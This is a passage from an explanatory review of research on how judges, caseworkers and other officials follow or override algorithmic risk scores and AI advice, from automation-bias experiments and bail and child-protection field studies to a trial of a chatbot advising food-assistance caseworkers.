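Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little, and most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment with fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by consulting them, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can complement each other.

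The ideal score is hard to estimate when every file is different. An analyst who knows all the answers can find patterns that no officer could have recognised in advance, which makes the officers look worse than they were. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate a high and a low estimate of the ideal score. Officers also save no time on a claim if they have to decide it before seeing the recommendation. An agency could limit this problem by asking for first answers on a small random sample of claims, but officers may then stick to the answers they have written down, and so behave differently on those claims than on the rest.

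## Do officials defer to algorithmic advice in experiments?

Since 2020, experiments on automation bias with civil servants, police officers and other professionals have found much less deference to AI than the original experiments did. This is encouraging for the co-pilot model, but some of the newer experiments made bad advice unusually easy to reject.

### Three teachers and two contracts

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked people in the Netherlands to act as members of a school board. The board had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and the other half that consultants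 had. All participants read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate.

The lowest score, a 4, never went to the teacher with the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which source to believe. The scenario was inspired by Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithm's score despite a good record.

The researchers ran the experiment with 605 citizens, then with another 904, and finally with 1,345 civil servants. Including citizens makes some sense because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers. The table combines the two groups of citizens.

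| Whose contract participants ended | Citizens, algorithm | Citizens, consultants | Civil servants, algorithm | Civil servants, consultants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with the lowest score | 11.1% | 10.5% | 4.8% | 8.6% |
| Teacher with the worst evaluation | 79.9% | 82.3% | 89.1% | 83.9% |
| The third teacher | 9.0% | 7.2% | 6.0% | 7.5% |

Citizens followed the low score about equally often whether it came from an algorithm or from consultants. The two citizen studies together could reliably detect only gaps of about five percentage points or more, so they may have missed a slight preference for the algorithm. Civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than the consultants.

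Hardly any participants followed the scores. Nearly as many dropped the third teacher, whom neither source ranked last, as dropped the lowest-scoring one, so some of those who dropped the lowest-scoring teacher may have chosen carelessly. When so few people follow any advice, the rates at which they follow a machine's advice and a person's cannot differ much.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the civil servants' reluctance to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had brought down the government a month before the survey. A third of the civil servants mentioned it as an example of how public bodies use algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent followed the consultants, a difference that was not statistically significant. This supports their explanation, although people who keep up with news about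 algorithms may have been more sceptical of them anyway.

### Advice that comes with its own warning

The Dutch experiment measures automation bias as how much more people defer to an algorithm than to a person who gives the same advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc chose this comparison because earlier studies of risk scores had only compared people who saw a score with people who received no advice. Those studies could not show whether the algorithm mattered or whether any professional-looking number would have had the same effect.

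An agency whose officers currently decide claims unaided usually needs to know instead whether the software will lead them into errors they would not otherwise make. An officer who approves every proposal, whether it comes from software or a colleague, shows no automation bias by the Dutch measure but would still sign the hotel cleaner's reduced award.

The experiment also showed participants the contrary evidence right next to the score. The equivalent in the cleaner's case would be showing the officer a proposed reduction beside a colleague's note that £600 of the income was back pay. The Dutch participants had to weigh two opinions, but they did not have to open a file, notice a discrepancy or suspect that anything was missing. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of what officers do when advice is wrong and nothing on the screen suggests it.

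Because the teachers were imaginary, nobody can tell which of the participants' decisions to override the score were correct. The researchers had told participants that the score was 95 per cent accurate but gave no such figure for the personnel officer. Some participants may have sensibly doubted that claim, while others may have distrusted numbers about teachers in general.

The experiment with Greek teachers did find that they deferred more to an AI than to a colleague when the marks were harsh. Participants could find the error only by judging the student's work themselves.

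### When the advice fits a stereotype

*Selective adherence* means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or prior belief about the person concerned. It would weaken human review where biased software makes review most necessary. If software wrongly marks down applicants from a minority, officers who are prejudiced against that minority will find the errors plausible.

To test for it, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc sometimes gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname, El Amrani, in the second citizen study and the study of civil servants. In both, they analysed only the answers of participants of Dutch descent.

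| Ended the contract of the lowest-scoring teacher | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Citizens, overall | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Civil servants, overall | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Citizens were more likely to follow the low score when the teacher had a Moroccan surname. The evidence is fairly weak, with a p-value of .042 on a one-sided test and .083 on a two-sided test. Most of the gap came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected an algorithm to make the bias worse, because its apparent objectivity might make people feel free to act on a prejudice. They found no sign of this, though the study was too small to compare the gaps for the algorithm and the consultants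 precisely.

Civil servants showed the opposite pattern and were less likely to end the contract of a teacher with a Moroccan surname. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made these officials more alert to discrimination, since the families it harmed were largely of foreign descent. They acknowledge that the officials may instead have given the answer that would look best, especially as a panel linked to the government had invited them. The data cannot separate these explanations, because officials would choose the same teacher in either case.

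### Police officers and their own hunches

Officers' professional beliefs can also affect how they treat advice. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested 124 Dutch police officers in 2021 with a mock version of a system that the police were developing. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case, an AI predicted the suspects' escape route and recommended one of two places to wait for them.

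The researchers had interviewed police beforehand to learn which place an experienced officer would expect. Cash machine robbers, for instance, usually escape by motorway in fast cars, so an experienced officer would expect a spot near the motorway rather than one on a local road. The AI recommended one of the two at random, with or without an explanation.

Officers trusted the recommendation more when it matched their professional judgment, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Explanations made no significant difference. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers can correct advice that conflicts with their experience, but will miss errors that agree with their prejudices and may reject good advice that surprises them. By this reasoning, a benefits officer who believes that people with irregular hours understate their earnings would find the cleaner's reduced award convincing.

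The result is more modest than the paper's language suggests. Even when advice went against professional judgment, the officers' average trust was between 4.7 and 5.0, which is on the trusting side of the scale. Selten and colleagues found that officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, but they mainly compared trust rather than decisions. They also excluded a group that received no recommendation from their analysis, so the results do not show how often the AI changed an officer's mind.

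Trusting advice that matches one's experience is not necessarily a bias. If police officers are usually right about escape routes, an AI that agrees with them is more likely to be right than one that disagrees. We would need to know where the suspects went before calling the officers' behaviour an error.

### Risk scores and race

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) showed 554 American online workers the records of real criminal defendants. Courts had released these defendants before trial, so the outcomes were known. Each participant estimated the chance that each of 25 defendants had missed a court date or been rearrested. Half also saw a risk score from an algorithm that did not use race, though all participants could see each defendant's race in the profile.

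Green and Chen measured a score's influence by how far it moved people's estimates towards it:

influence = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*)

Here *r* is the algorithm's score, *c* is the average estimate of people who did not see it, and *t* is the average estimate of people who did. If the algorithm put the risk at 50 per cent, and people's average estimate was 30 per cent without the score and 40 per cent with it, the score's influence was 0.5.

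When the score was higher than participants' unaided estimates, it influenced them 25.9 per cent more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. For Black defendants, participants were also 36.4 per cent more likely to estimate a higher risk than the score. Their predictions were less accurate than the algorithm's even though they could see its score, and more confident participants tended to be less accurate. Software that ignores race can therefore still lead to racially biased decisions if people respond to its scores differently for Black and white defendants.

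In a follow-up, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen varied how they presented the scores and added a task about loans. Almost every version made predictions more accurate, but in every version people failed to adjust their reliance to the algorithm's accuracy, and racial bias persisted. NeurIPS's summary of a talk on these experiments, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, reports that risk scores also made participants more averse to risk. A judge who reacted this way might detain more people even if the scores were accurate.

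Green and Chen warn that their participants were not judges. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a more hopeful result from an experiment with real child-protection workers, who decided which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate, sometimes with an algorithm's risk score. When they had the score, they investigated low-risk Black children much less often, at rates similar to those for other low-risk children. The paper's explanation is that workers without a benchmark may fall back on stereotypes, and a low score gives them a reason not to. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a score can reduce bias as well as increase it.

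Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers noticed very high and very low risk scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their decision, they tended to explain it away, for instance by saying that the algorithm relied too much on the family's history.

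### Reviewing an AI that is known to discriminate

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined whether professionals would resist an AI if they knew it discriminated. For the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany. Participants did not have to be public officials, but their jobs involve similar decisions about who gets a post or a loan.

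The researchers first had 528 other people act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a measure of their work, and decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender, as a measure of whether they would repay. The researchers then trained AI systems to predict these results from the applicants' personal details. The "fair" systems ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" systems used both. The generic systems strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

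Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either unaided or with one of the two types of AI. The researchers paid them according to how well a chosen applicant had performed, and told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not change how much people relied on the AI. They gave both types equally little weight. When the AI graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

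Even this weak influence changed who benefited. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. For example, suppose officers choose the woman in 52 of 100 evenly matched pairs. If software that always prefers the man changes five of those choices, the women's total falls to 47. An agency that saw its officers override the software many times could conclude that they were thinking independently and miss the effect on women.

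Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the generic one more when it agreed with them. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that personal preferences influenced decisions equally with the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. A simpler reading is that the AI's preferences were added to the professionals' own. On that reading, human review does not remove the software's bias, and reviewers' own bias still affects decisions when the software is fair.

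Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the participants and found that these people put their employer's interests ahead of their own views on fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's summary, *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

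### Cadets with ten seconds to decide

Training may help people resist wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

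Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of these rounds, and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. These percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right, because the totals they are based on match the number of easier rounds with any AI advice. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

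Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 45.1 and 44.4 per cent of rounds. Since the AI was right only about half the time, that would mean people rejected roughly nine in ten correct suggestions. The figure is probably so high because the researchers defined following advice as switching to it, so they appear to have counted participants whose first answer was already right as rejecting the advice.

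The cadets did pay attention to the quality of the advice. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when it was still being tested, while the public barely distinguished between the two. The researchers suggest that military and AI training explains the difference between the groups, but they did not test this. The public also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar.

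The cadets were also better at the task, with 77 per cent of their practice answers correct. The public got 52 per cent right, which is close to chance with only two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should account for some of this, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

### Why the older experiments found more deference

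The Dutch civil servants deferred much less than the students in the 1999 flight simulation. Expertise is probably not the main reason, because ordinary Dutch citizens also mostly ignored the scores. The experiments differed in what they compared and in how many decisions people made.

| Experiment | Main comparison | Decisions per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 flight simulation | Computer aid or no aid | 100 |
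| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Score from an algorithm or from consultants | 1 |
| Selten and colleagues | Advice that did or did not match police judgment | Up to 3 |
| Green and Chen, first experiment | Risk score or no score | 25 |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Fair AI, generic AI or no AI | 12 |
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets or the public | 10 |

The findings of the 1999 experiment and the Dutch one could both be correct. Wrong advice might lead people into errors they would not make alone, and do so equally often whether it comes from a computer or a human expert. That effect would appear as automation bias in the first experiment but not in the second.

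Competing demands probably matter more than whether the contrary evidence is visible. Both the students in 1999 and the Dutch participants could see such evidence, but the students also had a joystick task, while the Dutch participants only had to read one small table. A benefits officer with a full inbox is more like the students.

The West Point participants were under time pressure and still rejected most wrong advice. But they had answered before hearing it, so following the AI meant changing their answer. For an officer who starts with a finished proposal, accepting it is easiest. Overriding the advice also placed little or no extra burden on participants in these newer experiments, whereas it is often more burdensome in an office.

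The stakes were also low, since the decisions did not affect real teachers or suspects. Higher stakes could make officers check the advice more carefully. Higher stakes could also make officers reluctant to override the advice, if they expect to be blamed for a mistaken override but not for an error they made by following the software.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc emphasise that pilots and medical staff had used reliable automation for years and had learned to trust it, while most of the Dutch participants had little experience of algorithms in government. They expect deference to grow as officials get used to systems that work well, and recommend experiments in which people use the same algorithm repeatedly. Complacency also took time to appear in the 1993 experiment. Participants in the newer experiments in the table each made fewer than 40 decisions, the number an officer who reviews 20 recommendations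 a day makes in two days.

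## What happens when recommendations reach working judges and caseworkers?

Field studies avoid the imaginary cases and low stakes of most experiments, but they make it harder to tell whether a decision was right. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants before trial, and 12 of the 80 miss court or are arrested again. The other 20 stay in jail, so there is no way to know how they would have behaved if released. If an algorithm recommended releasing ten of those 20, nobody can tell from the court's records whether the judge was right to override it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

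Agencies also rarely assign tools at random. They usually introduce a tool everywhere at once, often along with other reforms, so comparing the years before and after mixes several effects. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments. In one large US county, child-protection software could display a risk score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones because of a technical limit. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used this difference to study about 130,000 records of children reported for possible abuse or neglect.

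### A recommendation without new information

In Kentucky in 2011, a court employee phoned a judge within a day of an arrest and described the case, and the judge set bail in a few minutes. The employee could also mention the defendant's risk level, which a simple points system rated as low, moderate or high. That June, a new law kept the points system the same but recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money.

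In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used the law to measure the effect of a recommendation when the prediction behind it does not change. In effect, Kentucky moved its tool from analysing a case to choosing an action. High-risk defendants received no recommendation, so their cases show how bail decisions might have changed without one.

Across about 131,000 cases, lenient bail (release without a money requirement) rose by about 50 per cent for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Albright treats this as an upper limit on the recommendations' effect, because the law also made employees report the risk level, which had been optional. To separate the two changes, she looked at the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. A jump in bail decisions at that border shows that judges are using the label. She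 compared the jump before and after the law and estimated that judges had already used the label in about 80 per cent of cases.

After this adjustment, the recommendation alone increased lenient bail by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. If 30 in 100 such defendants had received lenient bail before, 9 to 12 more would receive it afterwards. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, even though the label is unlikely to have given judges any new information about them.

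Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a visible mistake less damaging to the judge. Judges may face public anger for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but rarely for keeping someone in jail needlessly, because nobody can see that the person would have behaved. When the law recommends release, the judge can share the blame with the legislature.

The Kentucky data fit this explanation but do not prove it. They mainly rule out the idea that recommendations influence judges only by providing information about risk. Judges might also have read the law as a statement of how lenient the state wanted them to be, which would produce the same figures. It is less likely that they followed recommendations to save effort, since they could override one by saying "flight risk" on the phone.

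Evidence from elections supports the idea that judges worry about blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. The number of defendants who missed court or were rearrested changed little, so public scrutiny made these judges follow the algorithm more without noticeably improving their decisions.

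If blame does drive this behaviour, an agency's choice of which decisions its software can recommend matters a great deal. A recommendation to refuse benefits would reduce the blame on an officer who signs a wrongful refusal. Canada's immigration department avoids this by not letting its tools recommend refusals.

A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, although the tools recommended less of it for many defendants. This does not necessarily contradict the Kentucky result, because the two studies measured different things. Some defendants who received lenient bail would otherwise have paid their bail and gone home, so a rise in lenient bail may not reduce incarceration much.

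The brief also found that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. In Kentucky, this variation widened the racial gap. Albright's 2024 draft reports that Black defendants gained less from the same recommendation than white defendants with the same risk score, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants responded to it less.

According to the same draft, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who studied risk scores at sentencing, also found that judges may be more lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who have the same score. Overrides are harder to evaluate at sentencing than at bail because judges may have several aims. Young people are more likely to be rearrested, for example, but a judge may consider youth a reason for mercy. A lenient sentence for a high-risk 19-year-old could therefore be deliberate rather than a failure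 to predict the risk.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

Because bail has a narrower purpose, researchers can ask whether judges improve on an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city where software gave each defendant risk scores and recommended release or detention. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the judges overrode 18 per cent of the recommendations overall, including 12 per cent of those to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

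Researchers cannot directly measure whether most of these overrides were correct, because the people whom judges detained had no chance to misbehave. Judges may also override the software because they generally prefer to release more people, even if they agree with it about who is risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the city had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores.

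The judge had detained some of those low-scoring defendants. To estimate how they would have behaved if released, the researchers used the court's shift rota, which in effect assigned defendants to judges at random. Different judges therefore saw similar defendants, and some released nearly all the low-scoring ones. The misconduct rate among the low-scoring defendants these lenient judges released should be close to the rate for all low-scoring defendants. The researchers fitted a line through all the judges' results and extended it to the point where a judge would release everyone.

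"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" estimates that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Around 69 per cent of the judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release.

The broad result is more certain than the exact shares. The 90 per cent figure has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the share of judges who beat the algorithm could be close to zero or above 20 per cent. The figure for judges who did worse than chance is less precise, with a standard error of 14 points. But luck does not explain all the differences between judges, because those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

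The better judges overrode the software about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. Experience, sex, race, political party and a career as a prosecutor did not predict a judge's performance. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Angelova and colleagues suggest that police work may train people to decide quickly without considering alternatives, but they did not test this.

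The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The judges saw a report that included the defendant's address and any special concerns noted by court staff, such as a threat to a witness. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to the special concerns, which predicted more. They also detained more low-risk defendants after an unrelated defendant from one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime.

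In a survey, the better judges said they paid more attention to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail than the weaker judges, who placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race. The better judges also ordered treatment or counselling more often and required money less often. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because they could not assign judges to use particular kinds of information.

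The judges might have had aims other than preventing misconduct, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crimes or weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial gaps in whom they released, so there is little sign that the less accurate judges were giving up accuracy for fairness.

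### Two randomised trials

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first randomised field trial of AI risk assessments in judicial decisions. Between 2017 and 2019, judges there saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in only some cases. The PSA scores a defendant's risk from age and criminal history, and a local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived, which made the assignment of cases essentially random.

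Random assignment partly solves the selective labels problem. Suppose judges decide 1,000 cases without the tool and release 700 people, of whom 560 behave well and 140 do not. In another 1,000 cases, they see the tool and release 720, of whom 580 behave well and 140 do not. Nobody knows how many people would have behaved well if released, but random assignment makes that number about the same in both groups. The judges with the tool must therefore have imposed bail needlessly on about 20 fewer people.

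In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) applied this reasoning to interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Judges decided differently from the PSA's recommendation in 30 per cent of cases when they did not see it and in 24 per cent when they did. However, seeing the recommendation did not significantly reduce needless cash bail or the release of people who then misbehaved.

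The PSA would have done worse by itself. It recommended cash bail more often than the judges imposed it, and much of that bail would have been unnecessary. This result need not contradict the mid-Atlantic one, because the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only whether judges could pick out the riskier defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues also penalized the PSA for being too strict. A judge could be worse than an algorithm at ranking defendants by risk but better at deciding how much risk justifies bail.

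In a related trial in Utah that used the same scores, judges were stricter than the recommendations. They decided from paper files, without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 9,855 cases, judges required cash bail against a release recommendation in 52.7 per cent of cases without the PSA and 46.1 per cent of cases with it. Among only the cases where the PSA recommended release, the share required to post cash bail fell from about 80 to 72 per cent.

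| Where judges saw the recommendation | Decisions that departed from it | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city | 18% | Harsher and more lenient about equally often |
| Dane County | 24% | More lenient |
| Utah | 52% | Harsher |

An agency that adopts a tool from elsewhere can't assume that its officers will override it as often, or in the same direction, as officers did there. One reason is that each jurisdiction sets its own formula for turning scores into recommendations. The Kentucky legislature's formula recommended lenient bail for 90 per cent of defendants, when judges had been granting it to 32 per cent. The legislature could have used the same scores to recommend lenient bail for far fewer people.

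The Utah judges may have had good reasons for some of their harsher decisions. In cases where the judge did not see the PSA but it would have recommended release, 14.0 per cent of defendants who had to post cash bail were later arrested for a new offence, compared with 9.8 per cent of those released without cash bail. The judges may have noticed something in the police officer's statement that the PSA did not use. But Imai and colleagues warn against treating such figures as proof, because cash bail can itself change what a defendant does.

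They also question whether a risk score is the right basis for a recommendation. A score estimates what will happen if the judge releases someone without bail, but not whether bail would change it. Some defendants would be rearrested either way, and bail might make others more likely to offend. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant because bail would achieve nothing has made a sensible decision, but a study that measures only rearrest would count it as an error.

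### Screening reports of child abuse

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a child-protection worker must decide whether to investigate. In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its call screeners software that scored, from 1 to 20, the risk that a child would later be removed from home. For the highest scores, the software recommended an investigation by default.

The county later discovered that a technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault to test whether screeners would follow wrong advice. They found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

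The finding is one of the most encouraging for human review, but it does not show that screeners recognised the errors. A screener who ignored the scores and judged each report well would also disagree with the scores more often when they were wrong. Many of the errors were mild, too. The screeners had the caller's account and were evidently still using it.

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that screeners in the same county reduced the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated. The gap was 9 per cent with the screeners' decisions and would have been 20 per cent if the county had followed the algorithm alone. In interviews, screeners described looking at the family's whole situation and making allowances for the algorithm's limits. The smaller gap does not by itself show that they chose the right children to investigate.

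Software can also reduce racial gaps. The *Better Together?* experiment randomly gave teams access to a risk score for some of 4,681 reported families, and the score led workers to investigate fewer low-risk Black children. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, compared 121 counties and found that investigators confirmed about 1 per cent fewer cases of maltreatment after counties adopted such tools. The decline was concentrated among Hispanic and Black children and those at relatively low risk.

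A newer trial suggests that scores can help workers direct their attention. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial in which Northampton County randomly showed supervisors a score for some of 4,752 children over 14 months. The supervisors arranged more services and foster care for the children at highest risk and changed little for the rest. Children whose supervisors saw the score had fewer later reports of maltreatment, and the study found no evidence that racial gaps widened. Later reports are a useful outcome because, unlike rearrest in the bail studies, they can occur whatever the supervisor decides. They are still imperfect, since teachers and neighbours have less reason to report maltreatment at home once a child is in foster care.

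### How caseworkers talk about a score

Recordings from Douglas County, Colorado, show why a score may change few decisions. Eiermann and colleagues transcribed 41 meetings in which caseworkers discussed 207 reports for about 12 minutes each. Some teams had access to a risk score from 1 to 20, which they opened only after reaching an initial decision.

The caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and never questioned them. Middling scores did not help them choose between investigating and doing nothing. "That's a very neutral number for me," one said of a score of 12. The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score who were later removed from home. This could have helped, but nobody discussed it.

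Caseworkers had some sound reasons for dismissing scores that conflicted with their own judgment. The model used past records, not the new report, so it could not account for a recent divorce that had led a parent to start drinking. Other objections rested on a misunderstanding of the model. Some caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the model did not use those records.

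A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse because important details were missing. A score of 16 prompted one caseworker to look again at the child's cuts, which may or may not have come from scratching. The score contained no information about the cuts, but it led the team to reconsider evidence they already had.

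Eiermann and colleagues found no significant link between scores and decisions (p = .72). With so few reports, they could have missed a modest effect, and the tool was new to the caseworkers. The timing of the score probably mattered too, because caseworkers who have just agreed on a decision have a reason to defend it. Showing the score before the discussion might influence them more, for better or worse.

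### What officers know that the tool does not

Caseworkers in Douglas County and the better judges in the mid-Atlantic city both relied on facts that the software lacked. Such facts are the best reason to keep an officer involved, but the weaker judges showed that having them doesn't guarantee a better decision.

Officers may also disagree about how to act on the same facts. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child-abuse hotline, found that senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to order an investigation in similar cases with the same risk score. Whether a family is investigated can therefore depend on which worker takes the call, though the difference does not show which workers were right.

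Some overrides depend on circumstances that have little to do with the person's needs. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) examined how caseworkers in St. Louis placed homeless households in emergency shelters or scarcer transitional housing. The caseworkers had no recommendation to override, so the researchers inferred their usual rule from past placements and counted departures from it. Caseworkers departed from the rule in favour of a type of housing more often when places in it had just become free. Departures were most common on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and intake schedules might explain that.

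A benefits agency would need to know why an officer overrode a recommendation, as well as the result. An officer who raises the hotel cleaner's award because a payslip lists £600 of back pay has used a relevant fact that the software missed. One who makes the same change because the month's budget has money left would also be correct in this case, but could easily be wrong about the next claimant.

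## What changes when the adviser is a language model?

A risk score is a single number, and an officer who ignores it still has the whole file. A language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can summarise that file, answer questions about the rules, and draft letters and reasons for decisions. The officer may then see the evidence only after the software has selected and reworded it.

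Suppose the hotel cleaner's file runs to 60 pages, and a model condenses it to one. The summary makes no recommendation and lists the three months' earnings accurately, but it leaves out the note about back pay. An officer who works from it will still reduce the award and regard the decision as entirely their own.

The findings of Onnasch and colleagues seem to imply that a summary is safer than a recommendation, because a summary does not choose an action. But that advantage probably depends on people being able to see the evidence for themselves, and a summary can replace that evidence.

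Some errors in a summary also take much longer to find than others. An officer can check a misstated payment against the payslip, but an omitted payment leaves no trace in the summary, so the only sure way to find it is to read the whole file. Suppose the file takes 40 minutes to read, the summary takes five, and looking up everything in the summary takes another ten. The officer saves 25 minutes by checking only what the summary contains. Checking for omissions as well means reading both the summary and the whole file, which takes five minutes longer than reading the file alone.

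### A chatbot with adjustable accuracy

In *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues report the most informative trial so far. They tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food assistance but do not decide claims. Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The researchers made the questions difficult by basing them on common errors in real cases.

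Thirty-one caseworkers worked unaided, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had collected the suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and checked them in advance, so they could choose how many of a caseworker's 45 suggestions would be wrong, from none to 21.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Their average accuracy | Gain over no chatbot |
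|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49.0% | – |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57.1% | 8 points |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73.2% | 24 points |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76.3% | 27 points |

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the models of late 2026, but the results remain useful because the researchers set the accuracy themselves. A better model corresponds to a lower row of the table, though its remaining mistakes might be subtler than those in the test.

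The gains levelled off well before the chatbot became perfect. Caseworkers' scores began to lag behind the chatbot's once its accuracy reached about 80 per cent, and the gap was pronounced above 90 per cent. Even when the chatbot was always right, caseworkers answered only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly.

To measure the harm from wrong suggestions, Gosciak and colleagues used the 35 questions for which a model had given a plausible wrong answer. Unaided caseworkers got 38 per cent of these right. A correct suggestion raised that to 73 per cent, while a wrong one lowered it by about 18 points.

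Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions, where they cut it by roughly two-thirds. Unaided caseworkers got these questions right about three-quarters of the time. On hard questions, unaided caseworkers were right only 22 per cent of the time, so their accuracy had less room to fall. A correct suggestion raised it to 68 per cent.

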